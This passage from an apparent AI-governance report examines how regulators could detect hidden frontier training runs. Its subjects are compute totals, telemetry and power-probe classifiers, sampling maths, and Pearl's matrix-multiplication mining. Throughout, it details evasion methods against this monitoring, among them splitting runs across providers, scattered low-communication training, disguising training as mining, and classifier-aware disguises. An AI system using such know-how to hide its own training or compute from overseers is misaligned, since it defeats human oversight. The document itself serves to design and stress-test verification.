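The provider or regulator then adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, combining those that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time if they exchanged a lot of data. If a combination exceeds the legal total, or runs fast enough to reach it within three or four years, a person investigates. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a limit of three years, that speed is about 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which takes roughly 3,100 H100s and under 5 megawatts.

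Seferis and Fist consider three ways to hide a run: doing it in stages, spreading it over several accounts at once, and disguising it as another kind of work. They argue that the speed test detects a run done in stages, because each stage has to be fast for the developer to finish in time. Spreading a run over several accounts leaves traceable data traffic between its parts. Disguise fails because a developer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs. They conclude that detection is "probably both feasible and practical to implement".

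The argument is careful, but Seferis and Fist didn't test the procedure on real or simulated records. It would also work less well at a mixed site. The 40,000 GPUs pass 10²⁴ operations in about 21 hours, and if they have fast links, the procedure labels them as training even when they are mining. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because they expect only a handful of customers to be large enough to cause them. But at 5 megawatts, the speed test would cover many converted mines, including HIVE's 7-megawatt site in Boden if it is filled with H100s. Keeping the number of providers below ten would be hard, and some would be landlords with no record of what their tenants' machines did.

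The procedure also depends heavily on identity checks. It adds up the jobs of one customer, so if two companies secretly have the same owner, someone has to find that out before their jobs can be counted together.

Heim and colleagues hoped that a well-placed threshold would make structuring impractical. If each new generation of models needed ten times the compute of the last, a threshold just above current models would force an evader to use more than ten providers. Kaplan's disclosure that some models advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ operations weakens this argument, because a developer who needs only slightly more compute than the threshold could stay below it by splitting the work between two providers.

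### Training spread over many small sites

Seferis and Fist admit that their procedure would fail if the separate parts of a training run exchanged almost no data. They thought such training was unlikely to work for frontier models, since the experiments they knew of used four servers and models of up to a billion weights. Methods have improved since then. Rahman cites Covenant-72B, a model with about 72 billion weights that its developers trained over the internet with 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

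With low-communication methods, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while instead of merging results after every step. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of their changes and average them. Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff also wrote the draft treaty discussed earlier, built a simulator to estimate how much training a developer could do this way. It assumes the developer has two years, an internet connection no faster than many homes have, and sites with at most 16 H100s each, the limit below which the treaty would leave them unmonitored.

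Under those limits, a developer could pass the treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware, the European threshold of 10²⁵ with $31 million, and California's threshold of 10²⁶ with $3.8 billion. Rahman concludes that distributed training can produce models above every existing or proposed compute threshold without using any cluster that anyone has proposed to monitor.

The costs rise so steeply because scattered training wastes compute. The copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging many of them loses some of what each has learned. Small sites also have little memory, so the developer has to train a model that is too small for the amount of compute. Rahman estimates both effects:

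useful compute = operations performed × efficiency of the scattered training × penalty for a badly sized model.

After the penalty for size, the $3.8 billion network produces a model only as good as one trained in a single data centre with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4. This figure gives little support to Rahman's claim that such models could be as capable as current frontier models. The results for 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP are more worrying, because far more organisations could afford training runs of those sizes.

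The larger estimates also go well beyond any published experiment. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of 10²⁵ FLOP, and Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to models with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies. The simulator assumes unlimited good training text. Rahman considers the basic finding robust but the exact figures uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Rahman disagrees with Seferis and Fist about how much a site's data traffic would reveal. Rahman rates monitoring by internet companies as almost useless, because a site would need less than 40 megabits per second and most internet traffic is encrypted. But that rate can add up to about 430 gigabytes a day. A data centre that meters each tenant separately would notice that much traffic from a tenant that claimed to be mining, which needs almost none. The same traffic would be much less unusual for a tenant running inference.

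Rahman's main recommendation is to register clusters by memory as well as speed. The draft treaty counts only speed, so it misses clusters of slower chips with a lot of memory, which can hold larger models. Under the amended rule, an owner would have to register any cluster with more speed or memory than 16 H100s, meaning more than 15.84 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers or 1,280 gigabytes of memory on the AI chips. Rahman estimates that the memory limit would force an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half.

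The rule would not stop scattered training by itself. Rahman wants to combine it with a chip registry, short-notice inspections, financial investigations and rewards for whistleblowers. Spreading training across more sites requires more staff to install and maintain the machines, and any of them could report the operation. Rewards would work less well against a government, whose employees are harder for another country to reach or protect.

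Rahman expects the burden on ordinary users to be small, because a standard server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of memory. But eight GB200s have about 1,536 gigabytes and perform 18 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a single server's worth of these newer chips would exceed both limits. A treaty might justify registering that many owners, but an ordinary reporting law would probably need a higher limit.

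At a mixed site, the rule would exempt the Bitcoin hall and cover almost any hall of data-centre GPUs. Exempting GPU halls whose owners say they mine would spare those owners paperwork, but it would also let a developer use sites of a few megawatts without registering them. A converted mine of that size could hold thousands of GPUs, and Rahman finds that the hardware for a scattered run costs much less when its sites can be larger.

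## Telling training, inference and mining apart from outside

With a register of chips and a running total of compute, an overseer could know that a converted mine holds 40,000 H100s and that they could have performed 10²⁶ FLOP since the spring. The overseer still wouldn't know whether the chips trained a model, ran a chatbot or mined coins. To find out without reading anyone's code, the overseer has to rely on side effects such as power use, heat and traffic between machines. Researchers call this workload classification. In 2026 two teams tested it on real GPUs. It worked very well when nobody disguised the workload, but less well against some deliberate disguises. Neither team tested it on a cluster anywhere near 40,000 GPUs.

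### Why the traces differ

Inference needs only a forward pass, in which data goes through the model in one direction. Training also needs a backward pass, which traces errors back to the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training does about three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same text. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that this makes energy use very hard to disguise, because a developer can't train a model without the backward pass.

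That is true for a given amount of text, but an inspector doesn't know how much text a GPU has processed. A busy chatbot can process three times as much text as a training run, and so use as much electricity. Rahman and Tajdari met a similar problem when they compared how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Of 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, 101 fell within the range of training. The inspector therefore has to look at how the readings change over time, not just at their averages.

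During training, the GPU updates the weights after each backward pass. This takes little arithmetic but a lot of reading and writing in memory, so the power dips briefly. Inference never updates the weights, so it has no such dip. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the weight update was the clearest sign of training.

Large training runs also pause regularly to exchange results between chips. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, power falls by about 30% at each pause. Inference for many users runs in steps too, but the mix of requests changes at every step, so inference has no steady rhythm.

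Mining should look different from both training and inference. A GPU that mines repeats the same short calculation and exchanges almost no data, so it should draw steady power and produce very little network traffic. Memory use depends on the coin. Bitcoin's hash function needs almost none, whereas Ethereum's had to read from a table of several gigabytes, a design meant to reduce the advantage of ASICs. These expectations are inferred from how mining works, because neither of the 2026 experiments reports measurements of mining on its own.

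### A procedure for cloud providers

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud companies should do the classifying, in four steps:

1. List the hardware set-ups on offer that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed.
2. Run or simulate known workloads on each set-up and record the readings.
3. Use the recordings to set thresholds for each type of workload, or to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort new examples into types.
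4. Check the identity of any customer who uses such a set-up, ask what the customer is running, and compare the answer with the classifier's output. Investigate further where the classifier is unsure.

The customer's declaration makes the task easier, because the provider only has to check whether the readings fit the declared use. A law could also punish false declarations, which would give customers a reason to be honest even if the classifier makes mistakes.

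Six cloud companies told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they often collect suitable readings already, to improve their services. The identity check has less existing support because, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out, American cloud companies do not have to check who their customers are or tell the government what they know.

The evidence available in 2024 came mostly from research computers. Researchers had published readings from more than 3,000 GPU jobs on an MIT system, and classifiers trained on them distinguished AI workloads of ten designs with 95% accuracy. Studies of scientific computing had similar results, some using only power draw. Heim and colleagues gave three reasons for caution. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use. They had tested few kinds of hardware. And even a 5% error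 rate might be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Telling AI designs apart is also a different task from telling training from mining.

At a mixed site, the second step would have to include mining, with separate recordings for each coin the GPUs might mine, because hash functions differ between coins. A landlord such as Core Scientific could carry out only part of the procedure, because its tenants have the chip readings.

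### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide are enough to tell workloads apart. They recorded nine readings once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent and received over the link to the rest of the computer. Collecting these readings doesn't slow the job, and they contain none of the customer's code or data. Another method, which depends on Nvidia's debugging software, makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long.

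The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, using at most eight GPUs at a time. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that were disguised, and 352 were inference runs. The other 185 were non-AI jobs and idle GPUs, including 36 cryptocurrency mining runs. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total.

Rahman and Tajdari cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They classified the windows with a random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of decision trees. It classified about 98.2% of the windows correctly. It identified 98.9% of the training windows and mistook 3.06% of the others for training. When it was trained on eight of the GPU models and tested on the ninth, its accuracy was always above 99%.

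The paper gives no separate false-positive rate for mining, which accounted for only 36 (about 7%) of the 537 runs that weren't training. If all the runs had been equally long, the classifier could have mistaken almost half of the mining for training and still had an overall false-positive rate of 3.06%, though nothing suggests that it did. An overseer would need a separate rate for mining when monitoring a hall full of GPUs that mine all day.

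In each of five rounds, the researchers devised new ways to hide training and then trained the classifier to recognise them, ending with 20 families of disguise. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family out of its training data at a time. Its accuracy on the omitted family averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% if the average includes disguises by an evader who had studied the classifier's inner workings. That evader produced the hardest family to detect, of which the classifier caught 43%, and another of which it caught 87%. Among the remaining families, the lowest detection rate was 59%. The classifier caught at least 99.6% of the hidden training that ran on several GPUs at once.

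One family of disguises made training imitate mining or another non-AI job, which is the deception an overseer would worry about most at a mixed site. A classifier that had learned only from honest jobs caught between 18% and 27% of this disguised training, so an overseer who followed the four-step procedure with only honest recordings might miss most training that was falsely claimed to be mining. After learning from other disguises, though not this one, the classifier caught 99.1%.

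Rahman and Tajdari have published their classifier so that other researchers can try to defeat it. An overseer would probably want to keep the details of its own version private, because inside knowledge helped the evader so much. The results also depend on the readings being genuine. A tenant who only rents time on a GPU can't normally alter them, but the owner of the machines might be able to.

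### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current in the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 with a clamp-on probe, rather than using the chip's own readings. The probe took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time, and software on the GPU could not change them. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models, each running inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting numbers, copying data and leaving the GPU idle.

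The classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that weren't in its training data. Always guessing the most common type would have scored 55%. Accuracy was still nearly 95% with fewer probe readings, about 38,000 a second, so simpler equipment might be enough.

None of the 25 non-AI workloads was mining. Most of them repeated one simple operation in a loop, as mining does, so this probe may well recognise mining easily, but the experiment can't confirm it. The inference recordings covered a model reading its input but not writing an answer, which a real chatbot spends a lot of its time doing. Reading closely resembles the forward pass of training, which made the test harder.

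Another 680 recordings captured training under four disguises. A classifier that had learned from three of the disguises caught at least 99% of the fourth, except when the fourth was the hardest, where it caught between 48% and 88%. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule to detect the dip in power during a weight update, and detection rose to at least 98%. The rule raised no false alarms on the recordings they used to set it, but raised some on recordings they kept back for testing.

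The disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report the slowdown. At those speeds, the 40,000 H100s in the inspector's building would need about 120 to 280 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 86. By Rahman's earlier estimate, a developer racing to the frontier should spend no more than about four and a half months on a run. The disguise that slowed training least would just fit within that limit, and the one that slowed it most would take twice as long as the limit allows. The same kind of disguise was hardest to detect in both experiments, with detection rates of 43% and 48%. It suits adapting an existing model better than training a new one, so these low rates raise more concern about somebody giving an existing model a dangerous skill than about somebody training a new frontier model.

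A probe covers only one GPU, so an inspector would have to sample. Suppose a hidden job occupies 4,000 of the 40,000 GPUs, enough to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 86 days. If the inspector puts probes on 50 GPUs at random, the chance that none of them is part of the job is

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

If each probe recognises the training only 48% of the time, the chance that all 50 fail to detect it in one recording is

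(1 − 0.1 × 0.48)⁵⁰ ≈ 9%.

With 100 probes it falls below 1%. Some probes would raise false alarms, so the inspector should look for several alarms from GPUs that work together. The calculation assumes the operator can't keep the job away from the GPUs with probes. One precaution would be to fit identical sealed boxes to many more GPUs and put probes in only some of them.

### Ten hidden jobs among a thousand

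A classifier with 98% accuracy can still be wrong in most of the cases it flags. Suppose an overseer monitors 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are hidden training. With the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured,

true alarms = 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10, and false alarms = 990 × 0.0306 ≈ 30.

In the experiment, 97% of the classifier's alarms were correct, because more than 60% of the runs were training. When training is rare, three out of four alarms from the same classifier would concern an innocent customer.

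The calculation also assumes each job is classified only once, but the 3.06% applies to a 30-second window, and a day has 2,880 of those. If one suspicious window were enough for an alarm and the errors were independent, more than 95% of innocent jobs would trigger one within 50 minutes. Requiring most of a day's windows to look like training would almost eliminate independent errors. But the errors probably aren't independent. An unusual inference job that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in most others, and longer monitoring wouldn't correct that.

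Kimpson and colleagues designed their power test for long observation. It splits a day of readings into five-minute windows and raises an alarm only when the accumulated evidence is strong. The target was one false alarm per 1,000 innocent runs, and in 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, it raised three false alarms. It caught at least 87% of the runs under the disguise they found hardest to detect, which required 93% more compute for the same result. These rates would be excellent at a real site, but false alarms there could be more closely linked than in the simulation, and the overseer would need a separate meter for each job.

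Narrowing the list of jobs before running the classifier may be the easier improvement. The compute totals already rule out customers who couldn't have reached the threshold. If that leaves only 50 of the 1,000 jobs, including all 10 hidden ones, the classifier can wrongly flag at most 40 innocent jobs.

| Method | Innocent jobs checked | Hidden jobs found, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
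| One verdict on each of 1,000 jobs | 990 | 10 | 30 |
| One verdict on each of the 50 largest | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| A day of power readings for each of 1,000 jobs | 990 | 9 | 1 |

The first two rows use the error rates from Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, which mixed honest and disguised jobs. A clever new disguise would lower the number found. The third row uses Kimpson and colleagues' simulated results for their hardest disguise.

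Even 30 false alarms might be acceptable if an alarm leads only to a request for the job log and the mining pool's payment records, but not if the provider cuts off every customer it flags. The classifier gives a probability rather than a yes or no, so a regulator looking for secret training could accept more false alarms than a cloud company worried about its customers. An inspector would visit later, for the jobs whose records didn't fit.

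Even a correct label can also fail to settle how the law counts the compute. In reinforcement learning, the GPUs that generate a model's attempts are running inference, and in the earlier examples they used between half and 80% of the chip-hours. A perfect classifier would label them as inference, but California's law probably counts their work as training compute. Neither experiment lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training jobs. An inspector could look for regular traffic between GPUs labelled as training and GPUs labelled as inference and, if there is any, add their compute together.

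If a customer is allowed to make small adjustments to a model, a classifier may correctly label the work as training, but the overseer still needs the total compute used to know whether the run is large enough to matter.

### Borrowing from the search for hidden mining

Security researchers have worked for years on the related problem of detecting criminals and dishonest employees who mine on other people's machines. Rahman and Tajdari describe a 2019 study by Gangwal and colleagues, who detected covert mining from counters built into computer hardware, using a random forest and one other kind of classifier. Gargiulo and Kulp cite a 2023 method that detects covert mining from the magnetic signals a GPU gives off. Gangwal and colleagues expected that miners could hide by limiting how much they mined, but would lose profit. Similarly, a developer who limited training to hide it would lose training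 speed.

At a mixed site, an overseer could use such a detector to check the operator's declaration that it is mining. Mining is easier to recognise than AI work because most mining software is public. The overseer could run the program for the declared coin on the same model of GPU for an hour and compare the readings with those from the hall. If the hall's readings matched neither mining nor any known AI workload, the overseer would have good reason to ask the operator to explain.

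A detector designed to catch covert mining would need new tests before anyone relied on it to expose hidden training, because an operator hiding a training run would want it to find mining. The operator could also mine on some GPUs and train on the rest, so the inspector would have to check many GPUs.

### From eight GPUs to 40,000

The largest system in either experiment had eight GPUs, and a real cluster would differ in ways that both help and hinder detection. Large training runs should be easier to recognise because chips draw less power while they wait to exchange results. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, the training cycle changed its power by only a few watts out of about 370, or 0.4%. But a single chip has no others to wait for, so this result is a poor guide to a cluster, where they expect power to drop by about 30%.

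The same effect might let a meter at the gate pick out training from behind a hall of ASICs. Random changes in the power of independent machines partly cancel, so their combined size grows only with the square root of the number of machines. Suppose 10,000 ASICs draw 4 kilowatts each, and each one's power wanders by about 400 watts. Together they would wander by

400 × √10,000 = 40,000 watts, or 0.04 megawatts.

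GPUs in a training run raise and lower their power draw together, so the changes add up in full. If 60 megawatts of GPUs swung by only 10%, the swing would be 6 megawatts, or 150 times the ASICs' combined fluctuation. Kimpson and colleagues didn't include mining in their simulation, so this calculation still needs testing. The estimate would fail if something made the ASICs fluctuate together.

The meter would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the simulated detection rate fell to about a third. A billing meter that records every 15 minutes would be useless. Operators may add batteries to smooth their demand for the grid's benefit, and these can also hide the rhythm of training, so the inspector should measure power between the batteries and the GPUs.

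Other features of a real data centre would make classification harder. Rahman and Tajdari did not test chatbots serving many users at once, or the large data-processing jobs that companies run every day. Regular patterns can also arise without any attempt to deceive. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only process prompts, large batches of test questions, and a power-control cycle inside the GPU. In both experiments, the researchers also ran the workloads themselves, as in the studies that Heim and colleagues had doubts about in 2024.

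Data from real clusters would settle much of this, but companies have reasons to keep it private. *TRACE artifact* contains the public files from a study of how auditors might detect large training runs. The researchers took readings from a working cluster but can't publish the raw data, because the operator agreed only to the study. They also withhold a cloud provider's account records, since unusual hardware and timing could identify the customers. The 20,284 published test cases are artificial, and the researchers warn that success on them measures whether their rules are consistent, not whether the rules would detect anything.

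Sites that are still converting from mining could supply some of the missing data. Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the alarm threshold from a facility's own readings, taken when no training is happening. A miner that has just installed GPUs and has no AI customers yet could record several weeks of mining under an inspector's supervision, then run inference and a small training job. This would take little extra work and would give the inspector recordings from the same building, power supply and chips that the classifier would later monitor.

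### Testing GPUs with timed puzzles

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* explores what an overseer could learn without trusting either the computer or its GPU. The overseer sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer, which arrives later if the GPU is busy with other work. On an older Nvidia T4, a puzzle similar to mining took an average of 19 seconds alone, 33 seconds alongside a small language model and 52 seconds alongside a larger one. On an H100, a puzzle made of matrix multiplications took 2.3 seconds alone and 4.7 seconds alongside a model with 72 billion weights.

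The researchers ran the puzzles only alongside inference and reported no error rates. A slow answer shows that the GPU is busy, which is consistent with an operator's claim to be mining. The puzzles would be more useful for checking a claim that the GPUs are idle. Sending them continuously also raises power use and slows the customer's work.

Another of the tests measures memory and suits a mixed site better. The overseer fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a calculation that depends on it. In the experiment, the data took up 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory. Moving it to the computer's ordinary memory to make room delayed the answer by more than a third of a second. When the researchers tried to run a 48-gigabyte language model alongside the data, the GPU's memory couldn't hold both, and the delay revealed the model. The test used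 hardly any extra power.

Passing this test could work as a condition for leaving GPUs alone when their owner says they only mine, although the paper doesn't propose it. An honest miner of a coin that needs little memory would lose almost nothing by giving up 60 gigabytes, while a developer would lose most of the space for a model and have to spread the training over many more GPUs. The overseer would first need to measure how much ordinary mining delays the answers. Somebody could still train a small model in the remaining memory. The test would also be unfair to miners whose coin needs that memory, which could include coins mined by matrix multiplication.

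## Dealing with mining that runs on matrix multiplication

Most of the checks described so far depend on mining and AI using different kinds of arithmetic. Pearl, a cryptocurrency launched in April 2026, removes that difference because its miners multiply matrices, as a GPU does when it trains or runs a model.

Cryptographers call the idea proof of useful work. If miners did a useful job and then hashed as usual, a miner who skipped the job would have just as good a chance of winning for less effort. Each chance of winning therefore has to come from doing the useful job itself, and choosing an easy job must not reduce the work needed per chance. This is difficult with matrix multiplication, because a miner who picks matrices full of zeros knows the product without doing any work. In 2019 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, thought a solution was "probably not feasible".

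### How a multiplication becomes a lottery ticket

*Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication* (Komargodski, Schen and Weinstein, 2025) describes a protocol that solves the problem if one conjecture holds. Suppose a miner wants to multiply two n-by-n matrices, A and B.

1. The miner hashes A and B together with a fresh value from the blockchain. This commits the miner to those matrices, because changing a single number in them would change the hash.
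2. From the hash, the miner generates two matrices of random-looking noise, E and F, and adds them to A and B.
3. The miner multiplies A + E by B + F in small square blocks, and hashes the running totals along the way.
4. If a hash falls below the target, the miner wins new coins.
5. The miner removes the effect of the noise to recover the product of A and B.

The last step uses the identity

AB = (A + E)(B + F) − AF − E(B + F).

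Choosing zeros no longer helps, because the miner still has to multiply the noise and can't know what it will be before committing to A and B.

If the noise were completely random, removing it would take too much computation. AF and E(B + F) would each take as long to compute as the original product, so a miner who wanted the answer would do three multiplications for every one done by a miner who only wanted coins. Komargodski and colleagues therefore use low-rank noise. They build E by multiplying a matrix with n rows and r columns by one with r rows and n columns, where r is much smaller than n, and they build F the same way. With n = 4,096 and r = 128, E contains about 17 million numbers, but the miner makes it from only about 1 million.

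To find AF, the miner multiplies A by the thin part of F and then multiplies the result by the wide part. Each of these steps takes n²r multiplications instead of n³. E(B + F) takes two more steps of the same size, so removing the noise costs

4n²r ÷ n³ = 4r/n

of the main product. With r = 128, that is 12.5% for n = 4,096 and 1.3% for n = 40,000, which is about the largest size that language models use. Building E and F takes another two steps, which raises the totals to about 19% and 2%. The paper gives only the order of growth, n²r, and these percentages come from counting the steps in its algorithm.

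Low rank creates a new shortcut, though. A miner who set A and B to zero would only need the product of E and F, which takes little compute to get from their thin and wide parts. This is why the miner hashes the running totals rather than the final answer. With the same n and r, the calculation produces 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 intermediate blocks. Each depends on pieces of noise that look completely random on their own, so doing the multiplication seems to be the only way to get them all.

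That last point is the conjecture, which Komargodski and colleagues give reasons for but do not prove. If somebody found a shortcut, coins would no longer reliably measure how much multiplication a miner had done, and an overseer who relied on them would be misled.

### Pearl and the rush of May 2026

Komargodski and Weinstein later founded Pearl with Idan Sugarman, and Philpot dates its launch to 27 April. Pearl's matrices contain whole numbers from −64 to 64. When a miner submits a winning ticket, other computers recompute the relevant block and check that it matches the commitment and meets the target, but they don't check where the matrices came from.

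On 15 May Together AI, a company that runs AI models for customers, announced a partnership with Pearl. Arora, Cases and colleagues (2026), in *Together AI and Pearl Research Labs Team Up to Reduce the Cost*, wrote that every GPU cycle spent on training and inference could also produce coins "at no additional cost". Even as designed, Pearl's protocol requires some extra computation because of the noise, though not much for large matrices. Together AI began selling access to a version of Google's Gemma model at a discount of more than 25%, which it expected the future value of the coins to cover.

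A public mining program, alpha-miner, came out on the same day, and GPU owners rushed to use it. Tom's Hardware reported that an RTX 5090, a gaming card, was earning about $33.80 a day, although returns were already dropping fast. One miner said in a tutorial video that he had moved five of these cards from an AI rental service to mining Pearl. GPUs had seldom switched from AI to mining since Ethereum gave up proof of work, but the new coin revived the practice within days.

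### What the miners were multiplying

*The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) examines how much AI work the network was doing. At the end of May, its hashrate was about 24 exahashes per second. Basu calculates that this was equivalent to about 320,000 RTX 3090 gaming cards drawing 112 megawatts, slightly more than the inspector's whole building draws, and concludes that the network was doing no useful AI work.

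His best evidence is an experiment with a mining program he wrote, which filled its matrices with random numbers and ran no AI model. All 20 of its proofs passed Pearl's checks in a local test, and a mining pool then accepted 44 results it produced on real hardware. This is consistent with the protocol, which lets miners choose their own matrices. Pearl's own sample code also uses random numbers.

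The same program ran on an AMD data-centre chip, which produced 41 of the 44 results. It also ran on an ordinary processor and an Apple laptop chip, but far too slowly to be useful. So an overseer can't assume that only Nvidia GPUs will mine Pearl.

To see what other miners were doing, Basu searched alpha-miner, the most widely used mining program, for readable text. He found 4,803 pieces of text related to matrix multiplication or mining and none related to common AI software. While running, the program used 2.7 to 3.7 gigabytes of GPU memory, far less than he would expect a language model to use.

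Basu estimates that running an AI model alongside the mining would reduce the hashrate by 10–30%, so it only makes sense for miners who have a customer for the model's output.

This is good evidence that most Pearl mining was random multiplication, but it doesn't establish "zero". A programmer can hide or remove the text Basu searched for. He examined one program, and he reports the speeds of 8,012 workers in one pool without showing which program each worker ran. The pool had about 21% of the network's hashrate. The workers came from its 15 largest miners and made up only about 5% of the network, if each ran at the middle of the speed range Basu gives for it. A "worker" can also be a machine with several cards, so some of those he classed as data-centre GPUs may have been racks of old gaming cards.

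Together AI's discounted model is another reason to doubt the figure of zero. Basu calls the discount a financial subsidy, arguing that the company runs the model on its own GPUs, separately from mining. But Weinstein, quoted in the company's announcement, says the coins come "in parallel to inference tokens". Basu had no readings from those GPUs, so his study can't show which description is right. Tom's Hardware's *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, an article about the study, includes no reply from Pearl or Together AI.

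Basu also reports that rental prices for cheap GPUs on the marketplace vast.ai rose by 38%, while the share of them in use went from 57% to 94%. Prices for data-centre GPUs, which fewer people used for mining, rose by about 15% over the same period, so he attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to Pearl. He dates Pearl's launch to about March and links it to a gradual increase in use before the rush. If the launch was on 27 April, something else must explain any increase before then. The jump after 15 May is more convincing evidence of Pearl's effect, since the rental price of an RTX 3090 had been flat for six months and then rose by 90% in two weeks.

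The profit figures are the weakest part. Basu writes that an RTX 3090 almost broke even, but elsewhere that it lost 72% of its cost, apparently because he used a price of $0.76 per coin in some calculations and $0.21 in others. His own trial of alpha-miner doesn't match either claim very well. He spent about $5.70 renting RTX 3090s, enough for 20 to 34 hours at his rental prices. He received 1.25 coins, although his hourly mining rate for that card implies at least five. Pools that pay according to recent work give newcomers less at first, which may explain part of the gap.

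The price of a Pearl coin rose from $0.30 to $1.70 and then fell to $0.61 in ten days in May, so none of these figures reliably indicates Pearl's returns in December. An overseer judging a claim to have mined Pearl needs the price and hashrate for the dates in question.

### What a Pearl payout tells an overseer

Mining with expensive GPUs looked implausible earlier because other coins probably pay only a few dollars a day. Pearl paid much more, at least for a while. Basu's figures imply that at $0.76 a coin, an H100 earned about $1.63 an hour, or $39 a day. That was slightly above the lowest price for renting one on vast.ai and well below the median of $4.18 an hour. An operator who couldn't find a good tenant therefore had reason to mine Pearl in early June.

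The claim becomes harder to believe for a whole hall. Basu's speed range for H100s centres on about 600 terahashes per second, so the 40,000 in the inspector's building would produce

40,000 × 600 × 10¹² = 24 × 10¹⁸ hashes per second,

as much as the entire network at the end of May. If they had all joined, the network's hashrate would have doubled and each GPU's income would have halved, to about $20 a day. An inspector could look for that jump in public records. If the hashrate hardly moved on the day the hall supposedly started mining, most of the hall was doing something else.

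Pearl also undermines one way of improving the compute count. An auditor could exclude hash-based mining by counting only a GPU's matrix operations instead of its busy hours, but this wouldn't exclude Pearl mining, which consists of matrix operations. If the 40,000 H100s mined Pearl at half their top speed for 8-bit numbers, they would pass 10²⁶ operations in about a month without training anything. They wouldn't break a rule that counts only training compute, but a chart of their matrix operations would look just like a frontier developer's.

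For ordinary training, an auditor could probably subtract the mining at present by counting the coins earned. Basis Desk's *Pearl Unveils AI Proof-of-Useful-Work Blockchain* (2026), a machine-written news report, describes the network as still limited to whole numbers in November, and blocmates' *Nockchain vs. Pearl* mentions the same limit. Developers normally train with floating-point numbers, whose sums vary slightly with the order in which a chip adds them, and even a tiny difference would change the hash. So a GPU that earned Pearl coins at its full rate for a month had almost no time left for an ordinary training run.

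That argument holds only until Pearl supports the floating-point formats that training uses. According to Basis Desk, Pearl's developers plan to add them after publishing a specification and holding a vote on the network. A training run could then earn coins with the same multiplications that train the model. An overseer should follow that vote as closely as a change in the law, because it could suddenly make a whole class of evidence worthless.

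Many companies already run inference with whole numbers, compressing finished models into 8-bit integers to cut costs. In principle, the GPUs that generate attempts for reinforcement learning could therefore earn Pearl coins today while doing work that California's law probably counts as training compute. The same hour on the same chip could then be accurately described as mining, inference and training, though no source reports anyone doing this.

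How fast a hall earns coins is another clue to what it is computing. Komargodski and colleagues estimate that matrix multiplication makes up at least half of the computing in typical neural networks, and often 70–80%. A GPU doing real AI work should therefore earn coins more slowly than one that only mines, and much more slowly if it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, as GPUs running chatbots often do. Earning at the full rate suggests that the hall is multiplying random matrices. A rate of 60% is ambiguous, because the hall might be mining on three-fifths of its GPUs and training on the rest.

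### Asking for the random seeds

The commitment in step 1 of the protocol could support a stronger check. When a miner uses random matrices, the program generates them from a short starting value, called a seed, and the text in alpha-miner includes a label for a seed. If the operator kept the seeds, an auditor could regenerate the matrices, hash them and compare the results with the commitments in the tickets that the pool accepted.

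An operator couldn't pass off a model's weights as random numbers in this way, because nobody could find a short seed that generates them. The check would also keep working after a switch to floating-point numbers, because it shows what the miner multiplied, not only that it multiplied something. With alpha-miner, one RTX 3090 produced a ticket good enough for the pool about every two minutes, so a large hall would leave an almost continuous record. If the checked tickets accounted for the hall's full hashrate, the hall would have no computing capacity left for training.

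This idea follows from how the protocol works, but nobody seems to have proposed or tested it. Alpha-miner's source code isn't public, so its developers would have to add a way to save the seeds. Pools would also have to keep the tickets, and the tickets wouldn't show which building they came from.

Inspecting the numbers in the matrices is less reliable. Basu compared random matrices with simulated AI weights and found that about 22% of the random values had an absolute value above 50, compared with only 0.8% of the simulated weights, because weights cluster around zero. But when he drew random numbers that also clustered around zero, a simple statistical test could no longer distinguish them from weights. Basu was worried about miners passing off random numbers as AI, but the same weakness would let an operator using real weights claim that they were random numbers drawn in this way, and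 only the seed would show whether this was true.

### Side effects that still differ

A GPU multiplying random matrices may do the same arithmetic as one running an AI workload, but it doesn't have to hold a model, exchange results with thousands of other GPUs or update any weights. The table compares four jobs. The memory figure in the first row comes from Basu's test, and the other entries follow from how training and inference work.

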